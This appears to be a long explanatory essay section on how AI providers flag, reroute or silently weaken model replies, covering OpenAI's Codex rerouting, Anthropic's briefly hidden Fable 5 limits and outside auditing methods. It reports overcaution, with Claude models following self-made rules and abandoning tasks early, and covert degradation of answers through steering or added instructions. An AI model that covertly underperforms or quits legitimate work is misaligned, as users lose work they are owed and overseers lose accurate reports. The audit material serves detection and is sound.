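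To receive alerts, an operator registers a webhook, an address on its own server where OpenAI sends notices. The operator's software uses the ID in each notice to fetch the alert. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four values for the `error_type` field: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, and "other".

The alert also has a `reason` field, which OpenAI defines as a "customer-safe description" derived from the error type. In its sample alert, the error type is `potentially_unintended_data_access` and the reason is "Potentially unintended data access," so the engineers would learn nothing more from the reason.

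The more useful fields are `request_id` and `response_id`, which let engineers find the affected work in their own records. When `request_paused` is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may have kept going. OpenAI also warns that alerts do not "provide a complete audit history", so an operator still needs its own record of what the agent did.

### What zero data retention costs

Under zero data retention, the alert's `reason` field is null. An API customer loses little, because the field only restates the error type and OpenAI's documentation describes no other field as null for these requests.

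The loss is greater in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users can normally open "Review findings", read a full explanation and, in some cases, let the agent continue. OpenAI says that with zero data retention, it cannot give a detailed explanation and the user cannot resume the chat.

Zero data retention also makes the `cyber_policy` code harder to interpret. For other organisations, the code means activity has passed a threshold. OpenAI applies thresholds to zero-retention organisations too, but it also checks their requests individually, and a single suspicious request can trigger the same code. If a harmless request from the same user then goes through, OpenAI has probably not suspended that user.

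How far OpenAI can look back when a customer appeals depends on the retention arrangement. OpenAI offers several, some of which it can impose on particular customers for particular models after written notice:

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and replies | Can OpenAI staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI may keep them in abuse-monitoring logs, usually for up to 30 days | Yes, in some cases |
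| Zero data retention | OpenAI does not keep them, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material | No, apart from those images |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | They stay in storage the customer controls | Only if the customer shares them |
| Private Retention | OpenAI keeps them in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep those its classifiers flag | Yes |

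OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to find patterns across related interactions without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. A customer that appeals can choose to share the relevant content.

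If the system works as described, the customer would know more about an alert than OpenAI's own staff. That would be much better than a null field, although its value depends on how much a "full alert" contains. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when it published the plan in August 2026. It now lists the system among its retention options, and customers have to set up their own storage to use it.

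At the time of that announcement, Anthropic had instead introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Keeping the content lets a provider investigate later, but it doesn't guarantee the customer an explanation. OpenAI also keeps content for up to 30 days by default, and its API customers still get a `reason` that repeats the error type.

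### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

In February 2026 some Codex users found that a different model was answering them because of a check on their accounts. On February 5 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. The company did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI disclosed the rerouting in general terms at launch. The system card mentioned sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, was vaguer, warning that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". Someone who had read these documents would know that OpenAI might switch models, but not whether it had done so for their account.

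On February 12, a subscriber reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, that Codex had worked normally that morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` listed as the model in the finished reply. The log was accurate, but the user had to suspect a problem before checking it. According to a later comment in the thread, the rerouting came back even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

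OpenAI's account fits this. It said that the latest alpha (early test) version of Codex's command-line tool showed a message when a request was rerouted, and that all other Codex clients would do so within days. The notices therefore came after the rerouting had begun. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted a company statement that the notices would also link to its Trusted Access programme. In June 2026, *Cyber Safety* still described the wider rollout as a few days away, so it does not confirm that every client got the notices.

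OpenAI acknowledged that it might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. Users could report a mistake through the `/feedback` command or regain access to the model by joining Trusted Access, which required individuals to verify their identity. Verification did not show users which of their past requests had triggered the flag.

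OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks in Codex with request-level checks "in most cases", but Codex has different safeguards from the API. The API's current cybersecurity rules still allow OpenAI to suspend a user or a whole organisation over accumulated activity, and they add request-level checks only for zero-retention customers.

OpenAI's current help page on biology and cybersecurity checks describes slower replies and withheld content in Codex, but does not mention a switch to another model. Subscribers can no longer use either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3-Codex there, according to the title of a forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. A subscriber who wondered in February which model had been answering could not find out now by running the two side by side in Codex.

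## When a reply is weakened without notice

In February, the Codex subscriber could find the wrong model's name in a log. Four months later, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that left no such clue, because it weakened the requested model's answers instead of switching models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a *System Card* (2026) covering both it and Claude Mythos 5. The two products share the same weights, but Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and has more safeguards. Users could see when Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using Claude's outputs to train another model).

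A paragraph on page 13 described different safeguards for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most capable ones. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively, instead of handing them to another model. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. In the passage that Ready brought to wider attention, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

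### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods, each of which acts at a different point between the request and the reply.

**Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads. The provider's system might add an instruction to keep the answer general, or remove a detail that the answer depends on. The model then answers the altered request as well as it can, but the customer's log contains only the original.

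**Steering vectors** change the model's internal computations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that is associated with some trait. For example, they can run the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations during a reply pushes the model towards the trait or away from it. If *h* is the original list and *v* the direction, the model continues with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

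Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, the provider adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, two matrices of 4,096 by 8 would have only 65,536 entries in total, or about 0.4% as many. A provider can store these extra weights separately and apply them only to flagged requests. It could then truthfully tell a customer that the model's original weights had not changed since release, even though the weakened reply had come from a slightly different network.

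Anthropic introduced this list with "such as" and did not say which methods it was using. In the current edition of the card, the company describes the first version of the safeguards only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

That edition also gives some evidence of how blunt such tools can be. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The company monitored this during development and found no increase in apparent distress with the launched version. It published no comparable measurement of how much worse the answers became, so even a customer who knew about the policy could not tell whether answers would be slightly worse or useless.

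### How many customers it affected

On release day, Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The current edition of the card no longer includes this estimate, but on June 9 a commenter copied out the paragraph containing it in a Hacker News thread about the card, also called *System Card*. Both figures match those in the passage that Ready highlighted.

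Anthropic said in its launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. That leaves up to 5% of sessions with one, which is over a hundred times 0.03%. But the 5% counts sessions, not traffic, and it covers the visible switches to Opus 4.8, not the hidden safeguards, which caused no fallback.

An average over all customers is also a poor guide to the risk for the few who were affected. If those organisations each sent a typical amount of traffic, 0.03% of all traffic would be at least 30% of theirs. They were probably heavier users than most, which would lower the share, but a laboratory building training infrastructure clearly faced a risk far greater than 0.03%. The airline from the earlier sections faced almost no risk, because nobody uses its refund tool for chip design.

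### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic gave one reason for limiting this kind of help and another for doing so invisibly.

Anthropic set the limit because Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems, possibly without equally strong safeguards. It had raised this concern in a February 2026 risk report, and it said in the card that it was still uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms.

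Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a safeguard is visible, someone who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through, so the provider has to make the check robust against rewording, which takes time. An invisible safeguard gives no such feedback. Anthropic said it could therefore aim the check more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

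This engineering trade-off is real, but most false positives would have gone unreported, which weakens the claim that the method produces few of them. Users who are wrongly given a weaker answer will probably assume that the model made a mistake rather than complain, as they could if they had been blocked.

The secrecy was also only partial. Anthropic had disclosed on page 13 that Fable 5 might give weaker help with this work, so a well-funded competitor who read it could use another model. Anthropic did not disclose where the boundary lay or whether a particular request had crossed it, which honest researchers working near the boundary also needed to know.

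### What the critics objected to

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly released models, made the fullest case against the secrecy in his Interconnects essay. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict cybersecurity and biology requests and to tell users when it did so, but he asked why AI research did not get the same kind of classifier. He argued that treating one subject differently made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position. He was not reassured by the small percentage affected, because the few people affected included those trying to understand AI from outside the leading companies. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned".

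Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user (Engadget, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). He also thought Anthropic's policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

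Hidden restrictions could also distort measurements of the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes critics' worries that the restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking it. Suppose a university group tests how well Fable 5 can design a training pipeline. If the block is visible, the group knows that it has no result for that task, but if the block is hidden, the group records a low score and may publish it as a finding about the model's ability. Outsiders could therefore have underestimated the model's ability to help with AI development, where an accurate estimate mattered most because this was the capability that worried Anthropic.

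Other critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would still advance, and the gap between Anthropic and the rest would grow. Fortune (2026) reported that he proposed the reverse, in which the company with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier work and everyone else would have access. Howard said that the frontier would then not advance "by definition". That claim is too strong, because a rival with access could overtake the leader and advance the frontier itself, but his point about the imbalance does not depend on it.

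Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. He imagined a researcher working on Alzheimer's disease whose assistant becomes "a bit dumb" whenever the work turns to AI. Anthropic had said that most AI research would be unaffected, and the three examples in the card have little to do with medical research. But such a researcher could not have checked whether the classifier affected only the requests it was meant to target.

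### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In the statement, which Willison reproduced, the company promised that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see each time this happened. On the API, a flagged request would return a reason for the refusal, and server-side fallback would follow within days. The `frontier_llm` category in the current status fields covers these requests.

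The restriction stayed, but customers could now see it. Lambert added a note to his essay crediting Anthropic for the quick change, which met one of his main concerns. He still said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Howard's complaint about unequal access applied just as much to the new version.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the change might also lead to more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic says that it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would work on precision afterwards. The existing visible checks already produced false positives. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on the day of the reversal, the question triggered a downgrade to another model. A day later it got a normal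 answer.

The drawback may have been temporary. By September, Anthropic counted `frontier_llm` among the categories in which it measured few false alarms. If those internal measurements are right, Anthropic made the check both visible and reasonably precise within about three months, which suggests that the secrecy mainly let the company launch earlier.

People outside the company had little time to compare the two versions. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the card, a US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to both models on June 12. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the card's changelog gave customers a way to identify which earlier replies the hidden safeguards had weakened.

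### Disclosing a policy and signalling its use

Anthropic had disclosed the policy in an official document on the day it took effect, but it had not marked the affected replies to show that the policy had been applied. Engadget wrongly reported that the restriction was missing from the model's documentation.

Even a close reading of page 13 would not have helped an engineer tell whether the safeguard had weakened a particular answer. Fable 5 still answered, without a refusal or a fallback to another model, so the fields that report those events recorded nothing. A poor answer about distributed training could have come from the safeguard, an ordinary mistake or a badly worded question. The disclosure may even have made diagnosis harder, because it gave customers another possible cause for every disappointing answer in the field and no way to rule it out.

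Engadget and Fortune both described the hidden safeguard as a quiet switch to a less capable model, although Anthropic had expressly ruled that out in the system card. An engineer misled by this coverage would have checked the `model` field for Opus 4.8, found Fable 5 and concluded that nothing had interfered with the reply.

OpenAI had also disclosed the Codex rerouting only in general terms, but in that case the logs recorded which model answered. Users had less evidence of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in March, because the models stayed the same.

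| Practice | What the company disclosed | What marked an affected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | General wording in the system card | The model's name in detailed logs; notices in the software came later |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Purpose, possible methods and estimated reach, in the system card | Nothing |
| Fable 5's visible replacement, June 2026 | Purpose and fallback behaviour, in the revised card | A notice in the apps; a refusal category on the API |

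A general document such as a system card can also change after publication. The card's June 11 changelog records that an earlier edition described a different version of these safeguards. Anthropic rewrote that description, removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the old version, and kept a short passage on what the safeguards meant for the model's welfare. Recording the change is more candid than replacing the file without comment, but an auditor who opens the card today will find neither the three methods nor the traffic estimate, and has to rely on copies that other people made.

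The old edition also causes confusion. On November 27, 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* cited the June 9 card and described the hidden controls as still active, more than five months after Anthropic had withdrawn them. An operator who read the article could have blamed a weak answer on a safeguard that no longer existed.

### Limits built in during training

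The suspicion returned in November with newer models. Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had built a tool that sends such work to other companies' models. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is handling a request. He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, such as work on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip.

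When a provider weakens a skill in the model itself, it cannot flag each affected reply as it could with a classifier, because it makes no decision about individual requests. The skill is weaker in every copy of the model and for every customer. The provider can only disclose the limit for the model as a whole, and the value of that disclosure depends on how precisely it describes what has been limited. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Anthropic's statement that the changes restrain skills that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, and should not interfere with ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. Much everyday work on models could plausibly belong to either category.

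Arbus attributed the unfinished work to overcaution, the habit of following self-made rules for too long. The iXBT article reports early-stopping results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2. On open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left achievable work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

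These numbers support the users' complaint that something was going wrong, but they do not establish the cause. The increase over Fable 5.1 could come from the new training limits, overcaution or some other change between versions. Two findings support Arbus's explanation. Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Opus 5.5, which did not have the latest training changes. Changes to the instructions and supporting software also reduced the early stops in later tests, which would be less likely if the model lacked the skill.

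Users can try a rough version of that test. Infobae reports that Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has set itself during a long task and drop the ones it no longer needs. If the work then goes well, overcaution becomes the more likely explanation. If it doesn't, the user still cannot tell a limit trained into the model from an ordinary failure, or rule out an intervention at serving time. For individual cases, Arbus asked users to run the `/status` command and send Anthropic the session ID so the company could look into the cause.

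## What can be inferred by testing from outside

An operator can send more requests to a model, even though it cannot look up a session in the provider's records. The airline's engineers could rerun last month's refund questions, score the new answers and compare them with the old ones. With enough calls they can find out whether the answers have got worse, but finding out why is harder and sometimes impossible, however many calls they make.

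### Why more calls may not reveal the cause

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, A and B:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the observed replies if A is true, divided by the probability of getting them if B is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds on A by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

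Suppose the airline's tool used to answer 80% of refund questions fully, but its answers have become vaguer. The engineers are considering two explanations, that the provider updated the model or that a silent intervention is weakening replies. They think an update is three times as likely, so they start with odds of 3 to 1 in its favor, or a probability of 75%. Suppose either cause would reduce the share of full answers to 60%. The engineers send 100 questions and get 61 full answers.

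The probability of this result is C(100, 61) × 0.6⁶¹ × 0.4³⁹, where C(100, 61) is the number of ways to pick 61 questions out of 100, whether the provider updated the model or there is a silent intervention. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are still 3 to 1. After a million more calls, the engineers would know the new rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the odds would not change.

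The same 100 replies are strong evidence that the answers got worse. The likelihood ratio for a rate of 60% against the old rate of 80% is (0.6/0.8)⁶¹ × (0.4/0.2)³⁹, or about 13,000 to 1 in favour of a drop. The engineers can be almost certain of the drop, but they have learned nothing new about its cause.

This example counts only full and vague answers. Two real causes would rarely produce the same replies in every detail, and the engineers might notice differences in wording or length. But to infer the cause from those differences, they would need to know how each cause affects replies, and usually only the provider knows that.

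Operators and auditors can distinguish between two explanations by finding a test whose expected result differs between them. Suppose a model used to give full answers to 80% of an operator's questions and now gives them to 60%. The operator suspects that a filter reacts to the word "claim", but an update may have made the model vaguer in general. The operator rewrites the questions without the word, keeping the meaning the same. The rate should stay at 60% if the update is responsible and return to 80% if the word triggers an intervention. Of 50 rewritten questions, 41 get full answers. The likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.6)⁴¹ × (0.2/0.4)⁹, or about 260 to 1 in favour of the intervention. Starting from odds of 1 to 3, that gives about 86 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

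That 99% holds only if the predictions are right. If the provider had retrained the model and this made it respond more cautiously to the word "claim", an update would also predict 80% on the rewritten questions, and the ratio would be 1 again.

Four kinds of comparison can break a tie like this:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A pinned version (a dated release) against the provider's latest version | If only the latest version got worse, the cause probably came with it; if both got worse together, a shared filter or server is more likely | The provider may change filters without changing the version name |
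| The provider's endpoint against a reference copy on the operator's own machines | Something in the provider's system is altering the replies | Different hardware or software can also alter them |
| Paired prompts that differ only in the suspected trigger | The wording or topic matters | The model itself may be sensitive to the wording |
| The same prompts from a second account | The first account's history or settings matter | Routing may send the two accounts to different servers |

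Operators can run a reference copy of a model only if it is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights. With a closed model such as Claude, they could compare two platforms that sell it, but the platforms may have different filters, as Azure and OpenAI do. When operators compare two accounts, the second should belong to a separate organisation, because OpenAI can apply some restrictions to a whole organisation at once.

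Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, recommend hypothesis testing for black-box audits. They compare the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong, to a legal presumption that the accuser has to overcome. They accept that such audits cannot establish what developers intended or whether developers followed good practice, and suggest adding information from other sources, such as related open models or deeper access. A good test could therefore support a complaint by the airline that the service has changed, but not an accusation that the provider weakened it on purpose.

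### The cost of detecting a rare change

Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, 0.03% of traffic, shows how many calls it can take to detect a rare change. If every call has the same independent chance of being affected, *p* = 0.0003, the chance that none of *n* calls is affected is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000, so an operator would need about that many calls for a 95% chance of receiving at least one affected reply. On average, three of the replies would be affected, but the operator would not know which because nothing marks them.

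The alternative is to look for a fall in average quality between two groups of calls, one from before the suspected change and one from after it. The number of calls depends on two choices. The significance level is how often the test reports a difference when there is none, and the power is how often it detects a real difference of a given size. With the usual values of 5% and 80%, the number of calls needed in each group is roughly

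*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates before and after. If the rate falls from 80% to 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 calls per group. The airline could do that in an afternoon.

Suppose that only 0.03% of calls suffer that drop. The average falls from 80% to 79.994%, a difference of 0.00006. Because the formula squares the difference, each group needs about 700 million calls. At an assumed price of one cent per call, the two groups together would cost about $14 million. The result would still be meaningful only if nothing else had moved the success rate by a few thousandths of a percentage point.

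The calculation changes if the affected calls are concentrated in a few organisations, as Anthropic expected. The table assumes that the affected calls make up 0.03% of all traffic, that they all come from 0.1% of organisations (the upper limit of Anthropic's estimate), and that they are spread evenly through those organisations' calls. It also assumes that each affected call has a 60% chance of success instead of 80%.

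| Traffic of each affected organisation | Share of its calls affected | Calls for a 95% chance of meeting one | Calls per group to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30% | 9 | About 770 |
| 10 times the average | 3% | About 100 | About 71,000 |
| 100 times the average | 0.3% | About 1,000 | About 7 million |
| No concentration: all customers affected equally | 0.03% | About 10,000 | About 700 million |

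An affected organisation of average size can readily detect the drop. Detection is harder for larger ones under these assumptions, because an organisation with ten times the traffic has ten times as many calls to compare but needs almost a hundred times as many.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the number of calls. The hidden safeguard targeted requests about developing frontier models, so a laboratory that tested only questions about training pipelines might have found nearly all of them affected, and would then need about 80 calls per group. An auditor who sent general questions from a new account might never have triggered the safeguard. If a safeguard depended on who the customer was instead of what it asked, an auditor would need to recruit about 3,000 organisations at random for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

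*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing test inputs carefully can greatly reduce the number of API calls an audit needs. Its first task was to measure whether a model recognised toxic comments about some social groups better than about others. The method trains two small stand-in models that both agree with the replies so far, one showing the largest possible gap between groups and the other the smallest. It then sends the real model the comments on which the two stand-ins disagree most. The method needed 144 calls to get the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. On a second task, which used GPT-4.1-mini to judge people's professions from their biographies, it needed 340 calls instead of 1,748.

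These savings depended on a pool of about 50,000 labelled texts for each task and on knowing which kind of unfairness to look for. The more dramatic result also came from a model that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately made biased. An operator looking for an unknown trigger has neither such a pool nor that knowledge, and no method of choosing among prompts will help if none of them sets off the safeguard.

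### Comparing replies with a trusted sample

An operator who suspects that the model itself has changed can use a more general test that does not require scoring answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the starting point for most recent work, examines whether two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same model. One set comes from the suspect API and the other from a trusted reference, such as the published weights. To check for changes over time, an operator can use an earlier sample from the same API as the reference.

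Gao and colleagues compared replies by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. They then calculated:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If one model wrote both sets of replies, replies should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and the distance between the sets should be close to zero. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would explain, an auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

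In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten replies to each. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and quantized ones, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory and money. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve particular models) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

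*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It also found large differences between the outputs of copies of the same model running on different serving software. A provider could therefore pass the test while serving a cheaper version of the model, or fail it while serving the right one.

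### The rank-based uniformity test

The test that Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose needs only one API call per prompt. The auditor does most of the work on a trusted copy of the model:

1. The auditor picks 100 ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. The auditor sends each prompt to the API once and keeps the reply, up to 30 tokens long.
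3. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times with the same settings.
4. The auditor scores every reply by how surprising its words are to the trusted copy. At each token, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the reply actually used.
5. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the API's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If its score is higher than 93 of them and ties with none, its position is 0.93. A random draw settles ties.
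6. The auditor checks whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The last step works because a reply from the same model is equally likely to land anywhere among the local replies. A single position of 0.93 means nothing, but if most of the positions are above 0.9, the API is choosing words that the trusted copy finds unlikely. To measure the unevenness, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With *n* positions sorted from lowest to highest, and *r*ᵢ as the *i*-th of them, it is

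ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

Each term in the sum compares a position with where it would fall if the positions were evenly spread. The test reports a difference if a value this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some calls to a different model. They averaged the detection rate as the share of diverted calls rose from none to all, so a perfect test would score close to 1. For models rounded to 4 bits per weight, their test scored 0.64 for Llama, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, each higher than Gao and colleagues' test. For 8-bit versions, Zhu and colleagues' test scored 0.13 or less, so it mostly missed them.

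It did much better at detecting hidden instructions, which are closer to the silent interventions an operator might worry about. When Zhu and colleagues secretly added a jailbreak prompt (text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules), the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. But a jailbreak changes a model's behaviour drastically, so a short instruction to keep refund answers general could be much harder to detect, especially if the system added it only to questions about refunds.

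The main obstacle for most operators is getting a trusted copy of the model to compare against. *DiFR* (2025) points out that Gao and colleagues' test needs only text samples, whereas the rank-based test also needs the reference model's word probabilities. An operator that uses Claude or GPT cannot run a local copy, so it cannot use the rank-based test.

### Fingerprints from barely known facts

For closed models, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the official API as the reference. Its test is meant for customers of resellers, which may charge for an expensive model and quietly serve a cheap one. The test asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, choosing questions that the model answers the same way each time, even if wrongly, and that other models often answer differently. Common facts are unsuitable because most models know them, and very obscure ones are unsuitable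 because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

To build a fingerprint, the auditor asks the official model to suggest obscure facts with numerical answers, such as boiling points and the half-lives of drugs. The auditor repeats each question with different settings and keeps the questions that get a consistent answer. In the study, for example, the stored answer for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane is 126°C. The auditor then questions the official model again to measure how often it contradicts its stored answers.

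For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions and found a self-contradiction rate of 1.3%, or about three answers. Three answers are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, so the test uses the upper end of its plausible range, about 4.4%. A reseller's endpoint would fail if a 4.4% rate would produce at least that many mismatches less than 5% of the time. With 224 usable answers, the threshold is 16 mismatches. One reseller's endpoint had a mismatch rate of 13.4%, well over the limit.

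Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It caught only 72 of 85 in which the replacement was more expensive, because a stronger model often knows the facts that a weaker one does. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest endpoints, or in another 28 in September 2026. But 44 checks is a small sample, and if they were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6% would still be compatible with these results.

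The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, and creating fingerprints for six leading models cost $7.07 in total. Fang and colleagues send the questions in batches of ten, so several hundred questions need only a few dozen calls.

The test can miss a provider that diverts only some of its traffic. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it detected the substitution 95% of the time only when at least 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model. For replacements of similar quality, the threshold was 22% to 55%.

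The fingerprint test also misses some changes that an operator may care about. Fang and colleagues designed it to tolerate different instructions, temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) and attached documents, since honest resellers may change these. In 30 trials with such changes it raised no false alarms, while Gao and colleagues' test flagged the honest endpoint in 29. But Gao and colleagues' test checks for any change in the replies, and the replies in those trials probably had changed. An added instruction could make answers about refunds vague without affecting the model's recall of boiling points, and the fingerprint test would then miss the change. It also flagged none of nine endpoints running quantized versions.

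Even without a reseller, the airline could use the method by fingerprinting its provider's endpoint now and repeating the questions later. Fang and colleagues did this to see how long a fingerprint lasts. All 16 endpoints still matched after seven weeks. In September, about six months after the start, they retested 11 endpoints and ten still matched. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. Either the official model or something around it had changed, so an old fingerprint could have led an auditor to accuse an honest reseller.

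### Tracking word probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply. This grey-box access makes small changes much easier to detect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly from call to call, partly because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several calls at each of two times, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. As in Gao and colleagues' test, they shuffle the calls between the two times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

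To measure how sensitive probability tracking is, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some had a single step of extra training, and others had lost a small fraction of their weights. The researchers scored each method by how reliably it ranked an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking probabilities with one call an hour would cost $0.14 a year, while running the other two methods hourly would cost $332 and $146, respectively.

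Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. All but three affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of when providers changed something, so they could not confirm the changes and counted only large, abrupt shifts. The method may have missed smaller ones.

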